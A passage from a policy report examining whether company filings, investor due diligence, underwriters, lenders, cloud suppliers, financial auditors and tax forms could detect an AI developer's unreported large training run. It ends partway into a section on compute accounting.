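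Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $91 billion in 2025. A $225 million training run equals about 0.25% of that, and a run on chips the company already owned would add nothing to the figure. Other developers also use some of the equipment. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, Amazon reports the purchase and Anthropic reports the rent. Adding the two together would count the same chips twice, and Amazon's accounts alone don't show whose models are being trained on the chips.

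### What suppliers, landlords and investors disclose

A company that has published no filings can still appear in other companies' filings. The consultancy Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any. Most had nothing to do with compute and came from investment funds that held a stake in Anthropic, directly or through another vehicle. A few described Anthropic's contracts with suppliers in more detail than the company itself had.

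The contract with SpaceX is a good example, since documents from both sides are now public. SpaceX, which builds rockets and develops AI models, published its own prospectus in May. It disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's AI supercomputers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Cape Fear Advisors, the agreement covered two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, and ran until May 2029, but either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. Outsiders now knew the supplier, price, length and sites, which are in the Memphis area.

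On May 29, SEC staff asked SpaceX in a letter whether it had considered filing the agreement itself. Companies must publish certain contracts that are important to their business, and a published contract can contain technical details that a summary omits. The letter, which became public in July, shows that the regulator reads these disclosures closely, but the question was about what SpaceX had to disclose to its investors and did not cover how Anthropic used the chips.

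Anthropic's own prospectus, published in October, showed that the two companies had signed further agreements and that the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Someone relying only on SpaceX's prospectus would have known about less than half of the capacity. At $225 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the original monthly payment would cover five such runs and the later one nearly 14. Even with both prospectuses, an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic used the chips for one large run, for many small experiments or to serve its customers.

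Landlords' filings can be more precise about location. Cape Fear Advisors found that in July TeraWulf, a data-centre company, announced a 20-year lease to Anthropic. The filing gives the site (Hawesville, Kentucky), the power supply (about 401 megawatts) and the delivery dates (late 2027 to early 2028). As a rough estimate, the site could run around 267,000 H100s if each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. Anthropic will probably install newer chips, which should be faster.

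How much a supplier discloses about a contract depends largely on how much the contract matters to its business. A 20-year lease can transform a small landlord, but Google and Amazon can include contracts worth tens of billions of dollars in much larger totals without naming the customer. Cape Fear Advisors found other gaps in filings by Broadcom and CoreWeave. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for an entity that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Its filing referred only to "a customer", but its press release named Anthropic. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, announced a contract with Anthropic in a press release. Reporters valued the contract at $6.8 billion, but the consultancy found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's SEC filings for the year.

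Investors' filings also occasionally contain clues. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, disclosed a credit line that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. If Anthropic drew on the credit, that would suggest new capacity had arrived.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Hindustan Times reports that it has postponed its listing until 2027. The most detailed public figures on its costs come from its leaked audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They put OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and also one of its investors. Suppliers' regular filings and occasional leaks can show the scale of OpenAI's spending, but readers cannot tell from a payment to Microsoft which model it paid for, just as they cannot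 tell from Anthropic's rent to SpaceX.

### What an outsider can work out

Company filings are most useful for showing which companies could have trained a large model. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for more than 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the company is clearly able to exceed the American threshold. A listed developer that spent $50 million a year on all its compute could not have trained a model that large, because the lowest estimate in the previous section was about $99 million. A regulator could use this to decide which companies to examine more closely, but it would still have to check for owned hardware, whose cost appears under depreciation, and for free capacity from a partner.

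The accounts can also show whether a company meets the financial tests in some of the laws. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, far above California's $500 million threshold. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it has spent about $26 billion on compute since the start of 2025. It could hardly claim to fall below the FRONTIER Act's highest thresholds, which are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI-related spending.

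Location is easier to establish than electrical capacity. Filings by landlords and suppliers identify several sites, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the company's capacity in gigawatts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* cites two unnamed people who knew the company's plans as saying that it expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, almost nine times the capacity of the Kentucky site. This figure is useful evidence, but an investor could not hold Anthropic to it.

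None of these documents shows which model a company trained, when the training run started or how many FLOP it used. An outsider can sometimes narrow the possibilities by comparing filings with the developer's public releases, but this does not work for models the company never announced. Filings alone would rarely give anyone reason to suspect a run, but they could support an investigation that began for another reason.

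### Could the SEC require more?

Securities regulators could close part of this gap by asking companies for more information. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that represents investors' interests, recommended new guidance on AI disclosure. Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and describe how their boards oversee its use. They would also report how AI affected their operations and customers if the effects were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A company could do all of this without publishing a FLOP figure, but adding a line on compute use to the same reports should take fairly little extra work.

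There is a reasonable case for using the SEC. It already has staff who read filings, a public database and the power to demand corrections, while the new state AI offices are only starting work. Companies also face separate legal risks for false statements in filings. Ordinary investor disclosures sometimes include safety information too. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned in the prospectus's risk section that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated, AI-driven progress.

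The main objection is that securities disclosure exists to help investors, who do not need the same information as the public. The cost of training a model does not determine how dangerous it is. Someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares might care a great deal about an $895.4 billion commitment and very little about whether a $225 million run crossed 10^26 FLOP. Under the usual test of importance to investors, the company could often properly omit the run. It might also argue that disclosing a figure for each model would help its competitors.

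The law allows the SEC to require information from companies in the public interest as well as for the protection of investors. Congress also used company filings for other purposes in 2010, when it told the SEC to make companies report on minerals from conflict zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo and required mine operators to include safety violations in their reports. But a federal appeals court struck down part of the minerals rule because it compelled companies to make statements about their own products, and in 2025 the SEC stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in court. A requirement to report training runs would be easier to defend legally if Congress explicitly ordered it.

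Even then, it would cover only companies that file with the SEC. A private developer could train a model above the threshold without reporting it to the SEC, and a listed company might not report a training run until months after it finished. The European duty to notify applies to both private and listed companies, and its two-week deadline can start while the model is still in training.

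## What do private investors, underwriters and lenders learn?

A private AI developer publishes no accounts, but the people who finance it can see far more than any filing contains. Venture funds and banks can withhold money until they have read the company's contracts, budgets and board minutes. They could discover an unreported training run this way, but their standard contracts do little to prompt them to ask about one.

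### A private funding round

In a private round, a company sells new shares directly to investors it chooses. It first opens a data room, an online folder of documents for them to inspect. An AI developer's data room would normally hold the company's accounts, cloud contracts and list of shareholders. Investors also get a financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts revenue and costs for several years. A careful investor will want the model to separate research compute from inference, because otherwise they can't tell whether the company makes money on each customer.

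Even a detailed financial model is unlikely to list individual training runs, so an investor who wanted to know about them would have to ask in the management interviews. The investor could learn most of it by asking whether the company has trained any model above a legal threshold, released or not, and whether it notified the authorities. Lying to an investor about a specific fact is legally riskier for an executive than leaving a document out of the data room.

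The two sides then sign a purchase contract. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes free templates that many lawyers start from. Its *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020) covers a company's first large round and has footnotes on what each side usually wants. NVCA has updated the templates since then (*Model Legal Documents*). A developer raising billions will negotiate its own terms, but the basic structure is common.

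Most of the contract consists of representations, which are statements of fact that the company promises are true on the day the deal closes. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2023) lists standard representations on legal compliance, lawsuits, intellectual property and employment, and optional ones on matters such as export controls and data privacy. The 2020 text predates the compute thresholds and has no representation about them, but an investor could easily add one.

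### What the company promises about obeying the law

Without an added clause, investors have to rely on a general promise in the NVCA template. In it, the company states that it is not violating any applicable federal or state statute or regulation in a way that would have a "Material Adverse Effect" on its business, finances or prospects.

A literal reading of "federal or state" excludes the EU's AI Act, which contains the clearest duty to report a training run. The material-effect test also weakens the promise for the American laws. A $1 million fine would do no measurable harm to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so it could argue that it had nothing to disclose. Investors might reply that a scandal over a hidden model would drive customers away, but they would have to prove it.

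The template also lets the parties agree that the company breaks its promise only if certain named officers knew of the violation. This limit would not protect a company whose chief executive had ordered the evasion, but it might protect one where only the engineers knew, unless the parties also kept optional wording that treats the officers as having made a reasonable investigation.

Two other parts of the template make it harder to overlook a run. The legal promise covers subsidiaries as well as the parent. The company must also list contracts above an agreed dollar amount, counting all its contracts with one supplier and that supplier's affiliates as one.

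The company lists any exceptions to its promises in a disclosure schedule. According to the template's footnotes, preparing and reviewing this schedule drives the due diligence on both sides. A company that knew it had broken a reporting law, and accepted that the breach was material, would have to either disclose it to investors in the schedule or sign a false statement. The company's president must also certify at closing that the promises are true, which gives the president a reason to check with colleagues first.

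If investors discover a false statement before closing, they can refuse to pay. After closing, they can sue for breach of contract, even if they could have found the problem themselves. Unlike in a federal securities fraud case, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they would have to show a loss, so an investor whose shares had tripled in value, partly because of the hidden model, would have little to claim.

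Investors may also ask for a formal opinion from the company's lawyers. These opinions usually confirm that the company exists, that the contract binds it and that the shares are valid. They don't normally certify that the company obeys every law. The NVCA's footnotes suggest that early-stage companies may skip the opinion to save money.

A company may have many investors but few who have checked it themselves. According to the same footnotes, usually only the lead investor has its own lawyer, and the others rely on the lead's due diligence, even though each of them signs a statement that it is relying on nobody except the company and its officers and directors. If the lead investor doesn't ask about training runs, the others probably won't either.

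After a funding round, a separate investors' rights agreement usually gives larger shareholders annual and quarterly accounts, a yearly budget and some right to inspect the books. The company can generally withhold trade secrets and deny competitors access. An investor who saw in the budget that research compute had doubled could ask why, but the developer could fairly call details of an unreleased model a trade secret and withhold them.

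### Why underwriters look harder

When a company lists its shares, banks called underwriters sell them to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Underwriters can avoid liability through the due diligence defence if they show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate. For the audited accounts, they only have to show that they had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

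An underwriter's liability can reach the total price of the shares it sold to the public. Anthropic's listing was due to raise about $79 billion, so a bank that handled a tenth of it could in theory owe up to $7.9 billion. The bank would owe only for losses the error caused, and nothing if the share price did not fall.

Courts expect underwriters to check what managers tell them. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held underwriters liable over a prospectus for a company that built bowling alleys. Their lawyer had accepted management's answers without reading important contracts and minutes. Underwriters' lawyers now routinely read minutes and major contracts, interview executives and ask specialists about regulation. At an AI developer, they could reasonably ask who counts FLOP against the legal thresholds and request any notice sent to the European Commission.

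Private investors rarely get this level of checking. The NVCA footnotes say that companies resist making promises to private investors as extensive as those in a prospectus, because nobody has done the due diligence that goes into a prospectus.

But underwriters' work has limits. They need to know whether the prospectus misleads investors, and omitting a training run may not matter enough to make it misleading. Their investigation also stops when the sale closes. Anthropic set its share price in November 2026, about six weeks before New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, so the banks could not have checked whether it would comply with either. Underwriters also usually get paid only if the offering goes ahead.

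### What lenders know about the chips

Lenders that take chips as security want to know exactly where the chips are. The cloud company CoreWeave filed one of its loan contracts, the *Credit Agreement* (2026), with the SEC. In the contract, dated May 15, lenders promise up to $3.1 billion to a subsidiary set up for the purpose, which draws the money in stages as it buys equipment. In its announcement, CoreWeave (2026) says the equipment serves two customer contracts. Moody's and Fitch rated the loan just below investment grade.

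The table shows what the subsidiary must do.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Supply purchase orders before each borrowing after the first, and serial numbers of the server racks within 60 days of each borrowing |
| Location | Report monthly on construction and installation; try to get landlords to sign agreements on access to the equipment; allow inspections |
| Use | Rent out capacity only under approved customer contracts, apart from an exception that the public copy partly blacks out; report quarterly on operations |

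The lenders' agent can also ask for other information about the business and send people to inspect the site and the financial records. At the prices used earlier, $3.1 billion would buy about 62,000 H100s with their servers and networking, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. The lenders could work out from their own records that a run of that size was possible.

They would have much less reason to know whether it had happened. A lender cares mainly about repayment, and this loan eventually requires the subsidiary's cash income to be at least 1.35 times its debt payments. For the purposes of the loan, a customer can use the chips for anything as long as it pays. The subsidiary must obey any law, American or foreign, where a breach would do it serious harm. But this promise binds the company that rents out the chips, not the AI developer that trains the model, so a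 customer's failure to report a run would not in itself break the loan agreement.

If the subsidiary broke the agreement and failed to fix the problem in time, the lenders could demand immediate repayment and seize the chips. They would probably not do this while the subsidiary was paying on time, because they would then have to find someone else to rent thousands of used chips.

The lenders must keep the borrower's information private, but the agreement lets any individual, including a banker, report a suspected crime or regulatory breach to a public authority without informing anyone else. The person reporting may disclose only what the authority requires or what they reasonably need to explain the suspicion.

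Lenders know more about the borrower's customers in some loans than in others. CoreWeave (2025) borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 for equipment to serve OpenAI, so the lenders knew which developer would use it. CoreWeave (2026) raised another $2.6 billion in August 2026 against contracts with a range of customers. That loan lasts about five years and the contracts average three, so the lenders are relying on general demand for chips and have less reason to study any one customer. In March 2026, CoreWeave also obtained an $8.5 billion loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes it as the first investment-grade loan secured on such equipment and a customer contract.

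Guarantees can give lenders even less reason to examine an AI firm. For example, Broadcom has provided a guarantee for the entity that leases chips to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that this deal, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion and that Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, in October. Broadcom backs most of the Big Sky debt, so those lenders have to study Broadcom's finances at least as closely as Anthropic's.

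The same banks often work on several of these deals. Cape Fear Advisors cites press reports from July that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan would lead Anthropic's listing, and all three also helped arrange CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan. A bank might therefore hold a developer's board minutes in one department and a supplier's chip records in another, but confidentiality rules usually prevent the two teams from comparing them.

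### Investors who also supply the compute

Cloud companies that invest in AI developers are better placed than ordinary investors to notice a large training run. A provider has to measure how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, to bill the customer. It can usually also monitor electricity use and network traffic. A large training run tends to keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, but inference and large experiments can also keep many chips busy. The provider may not know what the customer is training, because it generally promises not to look at customers' code and data. Usage records would therefore give the provider reason to ask the developer about a possible run, but not a reliable FLOP count.

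When a developer uses several compute suppliers, as Anthropic does, no single supplier sees all of its work. A supplier that only leases out chips may also see less than one that operates the whole service. OpenAI relied more heavily on one supplier in 2025. Its leaked accounts show that about 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft therefore probably had an unusually full view of at least the compute that served OpenAI's customers.

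The suppliers also have a lot to lose by reporting a customer. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and together they have conditionally promised up to $35 billion more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute worth hundreds of billions of dollars and earn fees by reselling Claude. Sales through their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

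All three companies also compete with Anthropic, so they might benefit if a regulator delayed one of its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. But a provider that gave a regulator a customer's private records to hurt that customer would alarm its other customers, and might break its contract unless the law required the disclosure. A regulator that wants this information will probably have to demand it.

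### Leaked fundraising documents

Investors' documents sometimes become public. In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic investor presentation. The company planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model it called "Claude-Next". It expected the model to need around 10^25 FLOP and tens of thousands of chips. Eight months later, EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP as the compute threshold in the AI Act.

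Developers rarely publish a FLOP figure for a model before they train it, but they have good reason to give one to investors, because a plan for a very large training run helps explain why they need the money. A company that wanted to hide a run from a regulator might therefore still describe it to investors, at least if it needed to raise money for the run.

Leaks about OpenAI have mostly given spending totals. In September 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's documents for prospective investors projected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion that year. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that OpenAI projected spending as much as $9.5 billion a year on training compute by 2026, enough for about 42 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $225 million each.

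These documents are forecasts, and plans change. A regulator could still use them to decide which developers to question, but relying on them would be unwise because their release depends on someone breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### Would investors want to know?

Investors look for risks to their returns, and an undetected breach may not be one. Someone who owns 1% of a company bears about $10,000 of a $1 million fine, but could gain far more if evading the law lets the company release a better model sooner. Investors who suspect a breach therefore have a financial reason not to ask about it. A European fine of up to 3% of turnover is harder to dismiss, though, and some funds would refuse to back a company that they knew was breaking the law.

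Private investors have also missed frauds that they had strong reasons to find. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million, according to the SEC, although its own machine could perform only a few of the tests the company offered. Some investors invested large sums without hiring scientists to check the technology. Former employees and The Wall Street Journal exposed the company in 2015, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

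The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after secretly passing customers' money to a trading firm that its founder also owned. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, lost $275 million. It said it had spent about eight months on due diligence and reviewed FTX's audited accounts.

These cases may make due diligence look worse than it is, because deals that investors turn down rarely become news. When Google's venture fund, GV, was considering an investment in Theranos, it sent a member of its team to a pharmacy to take the blood test. The visit raised enough doubts that GV didn't invest. An investor could check an AI developer just as directly by asking for the records of its largest training runs and comparing them with its notifications. This would take little effort, but an investor would have to care whether the two matched.

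### Developers without outside investors

A developer that pays for its own research avoids even these checks. In early 2025, press reports said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had no outside investors and was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

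The two figures are compatible because one covers a single run and the other covers years of equipment purchases. But outsiders had no prospectus or leaked investor presentation to check either figure against. MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, had to show underwriters their financial records before selling shares in Hong Kong.

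## Would a financial audit find an unreported training run?

An ordinary audit would probably miss an unreported training run, even though auditors return every year and see more of a company's records than most of the people who finance it do. This is because a company can leave a run out of its AI reports and still record its cost correctly in its financial accounts.

### What auditors test

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. To form that opinion, the auditor treats each figure as a set of claims by management and tests those claims on samples of transactions. The table shows how this works for compute.

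| Claim | Typical test |
|---|---|
| The assets exist | Pick chips from the company's asset register and find them in the data centre |
| The costs are complete | Look through bills that arrived after the year-end for compute the company used before it |
| The values are right | Compare prices with contracts, and check how many years the company expects to use its chips |
| The items are in the right place | Check whether a cost belongs under research or under serving customers |

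Suppose a developer spends $225 million renting chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and records the rent as a research expense in the correct quarter. The bill is genuine and recorded correctly, so the auditor has nothing to correct, and this would be true even if the run had cost ten times as much. The accounts don't show whether the company sent the European Commission the required notice.

An audit is more likely to catch an unreported training run if someone has also falsified the accounts. For example, if a company recorded the rent for the run's computing power as a cost of serving customers, an auditor might notice that customer use had not risen to match.

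### A materiality example

Auditors decide early how large an error must be to matter. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company close to breaking even, whose profit is too small or erratic to be a useful base, many auditors use 0.5% to 1% of revenue instead.

Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, full-year revenue will be about $50 billion.

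| Year | Revenue | Materiality at 0.5% to 1% | $225 million run as a multiple of materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $23–46 million | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| 2026 (projected) | $50 billion | $250–500 million | 0.45 to 0.9 |

The auditor's actual materiality level is not public, and the auditor may have used another method to set it. But on these assumptions, a run that would have cost several times the materiality level in 2025 would fall below it in 2026. A run at the European threshold, costing $22.5 million, would fall below it in both years.

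Auditors also set a lower working figure, often 50% to 75% of the main one, so that several small errors don't add up to a large one unnoticed. At the bottom of the 2026 range, this would be $125–188 million, and an auditor would normally examine any single item above it. But a training run rarely appears as a single item, because its cost is spread over monthly bills that also cover other work. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. An auditor would certainly check bills of that size and would find them correct.

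In guidance issued in 1999, SEC staff warned companies and auditors that even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction or affects compliance with regulations. The guidance would help if a company had disguised the cost of a run, but it applies only where the accounts contain a misstatement.

### Where auditors come across compute

The audit test most useful for finding an unreported training run is the one that checks how a company splits its compute costs between research and serving customers. Companies have a motive to misstate this split, because investors pay close attention to gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, moving $225 million from Anthropic's cost of revenue to research would have raised its gross margin from about 85.4% to 86.8%. At a company that pools its chips, an auditor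 has to test the split against usage records, and some of those records may name the team or job that used the chips. But the auditor only needs to know that the work was research, and has no reason to add up the hours for one model.

Chip counts and leases show how much capacity a company has. Auditors may visit data centres to confirm that equipment exists, and they ask whether any of it is idle, since idle equipment may be worth less than its recorded value. For rented compute, they compare invoices with contracts and sometimes ask the supplier to confirm the amounts. An invoice based on usage may give chip-hours by month and location, which is enough to work out the largest training run the capacity could have supported.

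Auditors of large listed companies also give an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting. They might test who can approve a cloud contract, or who can change the labels that assign chips to research. A newly listed company normally doesn't need this opinion until its second annual report, which for Anthropic would be due in early 2028. A company could pass without any procedure for counting FLOP, because that count does not affect the accounts.

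International accounting standards, which most large companies outside the US use, can produce more detail. They require a company to record development spending as an asset once a project meets certain conditions, including that the company can measure its cost reliably. A developer that records a model this way has to track the model's cost separately, and the auditor will test the figure.

Audit firms in the US must keep their working papers for seven years. For an AI developer, these could include contracts, samples of invoices, lists of chips and a description of how the company divides its compute costs. An investigator with the power to demand the papers could use them to establish how much computing capacity the company had and when.

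The engineering records would be far more direct evidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists what a developer should know shortly before a large run starts: the chips assigned to each phase of training, their estimated utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely durations. The developer would have these records between a few days and two weeks before training began, but a financial auditor would seldom have reason to ask for them.

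### The research tax credit

American companies that claim the federal research tax credit may soon have to report some of their computing costs to the government by project. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has added a section to Form 6765, the form for claiming the credit, where companies report their spending on each "business component", meaning a product, process or piece of software that the research is meant to create or improve. One column covers the cost of renting or leasing computers. The IRS made the section optional for the 2024 and 2025 tax years and scheduled it to become compulsory for most claimants from the 2026 tax year, so companies would file the first compulsory versions in 2027.

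Companies report their largest components first and continue until they have covered 80% of their qualifying spending or reached 50 components. A $225 million rental for one model could account for much of a component's total. But a company might reasonably treat a whole family of models as one component, and companies do not have to report FLOP on the form. The credit also excludes research outside the US and the depreciation of chips the company owns.

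Auditors look at large tax credits because they affect the tax charge in the accounts, so they may see the list and the calculations behind it. An AI regulator generally won't see them, since federal law keeps tax returns confidential. The form is more useful for giving companies a reason to keep records by project, which an investigator could later request from the company.

### What auditors must do about illegal acts

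Auditors of US listed companies have to consider illegal acts as well as check the figures, under standard AS 2405 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They have to look for breaches of laws that directly determine amounts in the accounts, such as tax law, as carefully as they look for other errors. They don't normally have to search for breaches of laws that affect the accounts only indirectly, for example through a fine, and this group includes the AI reporting laws. For laws in this group, auditors ask management about compliance and investigate if something specific comes to their attention.

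Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what happens once an auditor does come across a possible illegal act, which can include failing to do something the law requires:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act has probably occurred and what it could mean for the accounts, including fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows.
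3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and management and the board fail to deal with it properly, the auditor reports to the full board when the failure would justify changing the audit opinion or resigning.
4. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must give the SEC its report within another business day, even if it resigns.

An auditor who came across an email about an unsent notification would therefore have to act on it, but the matter would reach the SEC only if the effect on the accounts was material. A $1 million state penalty would hardly ever be material, but a European fine could be, since 3% of $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, or three to six times the materiality range above.

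Leaving out a potential fine that large could also make the accounts misleading. US accounting rules require a company to disclose a possible loss from a claim nobody has made yet if someone will probably make it and the company has a reasonable chance of losing. A company that had knowingly broken the European rule might argue that it didn't have to disclose the fine because regulators would probably never find out. That argument would be uncomfortable to put in writing to an auditor, and SEC rules forbid officers and directors to mislead auditors. But the auditor would have to know about the run to ask why the company hadn't disclosed the fine.

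A similar international standard, ISA 250, goes a little further. If a law is fundamental to a company's business, or breaking it could bring a material penalty, the auditor must ask management whether the company complies and inspect any correspondence with the relevant authorities. For a European developer, this could include letters to and from the Commission's AI Office. An auditor who found no notification there might ask whether the company needed to send one, but would have to rely on the engineers for the answer.

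In June 2023, the PCAOB proposed to widen American auditors' duties considerably. Auditors would have had to identify the laws whose breach could materially affect a company's accounts, assess the risk of a breach and plan work to detect one. At a large AI developer, those laws would probably have included the European law. Two of the board's five members voted against the proposal, and audit firms objected that it would be expensive and require legal judgements outside auditors' expertise.

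*PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024) reports that on November 18, 2024, soon after the presidential election, a spokesperson said the PCAOB would take no further action that year on its 2023 proposal. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) describes a June 2026 consultation that asked whether to reconsider AS 2405, taking account of the earlier criticism and of international standards. The auditing profession now seems more willing to discuss the idea. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommends giving priority to projects on legal compliance and fraud, though this does not amount to support for the 2023 proposal. The PCAOB revised its agenda at the end of September, according to CPA Practice Advisor, but any change to the standard would still require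 a new proposal, public comment and SEC approval.

Even under the 2023 version, an audit team would have needed someone who could read a computing cluster's records to find a model missing from the company's list. Without that person, the team could still have confirmed that the company had a procedure for counting FLOP and had applied it to the models on the list.

### Who usually uncovers wrongdoing

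Auditors don't have a strong record of exposing fraud, even when it involves the accounts. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They drew the cases from securities lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, leaving out those that looked frivolous.

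No single group dominated the detections in the study. Employees accounted for about 17%, the media and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such claims were not available.

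The study could include only frauds that someone had discovered. It may also understate auditors' contribution, because it would miss cases in which an auditor made a company correct its figures before publication. But most of the frauds it covered distorted financial statements, the subject auditors know best, and a failure to report a training run is much further from their work.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, has more recent figures. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), the same share as in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, 55% of the tips came from employees, and tips exposed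 almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the cases. In earlier editions, external auditors found around 3% or 4% of cases.

These cases are less like a hidden training run than those in the academic study. Most involve people stealing from or deceiving their own employer, and the median loss was $104,000. The sample is also limited to cases that the association's members happened to investigate. Still, the typical case went on for 12 months before anyone noticed, which is long enough for a developer to train and release a model.

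Directors who oversee audits also rely on staff to report fraud. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs' discussions of fraud with auditors focused on whistleblower programmes and hotlines as ways to detect it.

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different violations by an AI developer. If the developer had built a secret cluster, the witnesses would include finance, procurement and legal staff. If it had misused a known cluster, they list researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered or coordinated the work, and the people who manage or oversee the cluster, but not finance staff. An auditor who talks mostly to the finance department may therefore be questioning people who do not know that the run took place.

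### Safety audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual compliance audits from 2028. A missing safety report would matter in those audits even if it didn't affect the accounts. The auditor would also have a reason to speak to engineers, whom a financial auditor may never meet.

An auditor who works from the developer's own list of models could check every model on it and still miss one that was left off. Financial auditors face the same problem when they search for unrecorded bills. They start from evidence outside the ledger, such as later payments and suppliers' statements, and work back to see whether the ledger is complete. A safety auditor could similarly start with the cluster's usage records and ask which model each large block of chip-hours produced.

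How much such an auditor can see depends on access rules. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026 and given auditors the unredacted material they needed. The 2025 text of a later California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027. The agency would publish a register of auditors and let people report misconduct. A register could help developers find credible auditors and discourage bad ones, but it would not in itself require any company to have an audit or open its computing records.

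| | Financial audit | Illinois safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the accounts fairly stated? | Does the developer comply with the safety law? |
| Starting point | Ledgers, contracts and invoices | The developer's legal duties and safety documents |
| Would a missing AI report count against the company? | Usually only through its effect on the accounts | Yes, if the law required the report |
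| Start | Already compulsory for listed companies | 2028 |

Safety auditors will also have much less established practice to draw on than financial auditors, who have detailed standards and a regulator that inspects their work. Methods for checking an AI developer's claims about compute are still largely at the research stage.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the method closest to a financial audit. A checker adds up the work a developer says its chips have done, compares the total with the chips' capacity, and asks about the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of chip activity that a data centre would use to show it had too few chip-hours left for a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues argue that compute suits this approach better than data or algorithms, because AI chips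 are specialised and take up a lot of space, while a dataset fits on a few disks.

Baker and colleagues convert declared FLOP into chip-hours with the same division used earlier to estimate the cost of a run. Over 90 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 10,000 × 24 × 90, or 21.6 million, chip-hours available. At peak speed, one chip performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour. Suppose the developer declares the following work.

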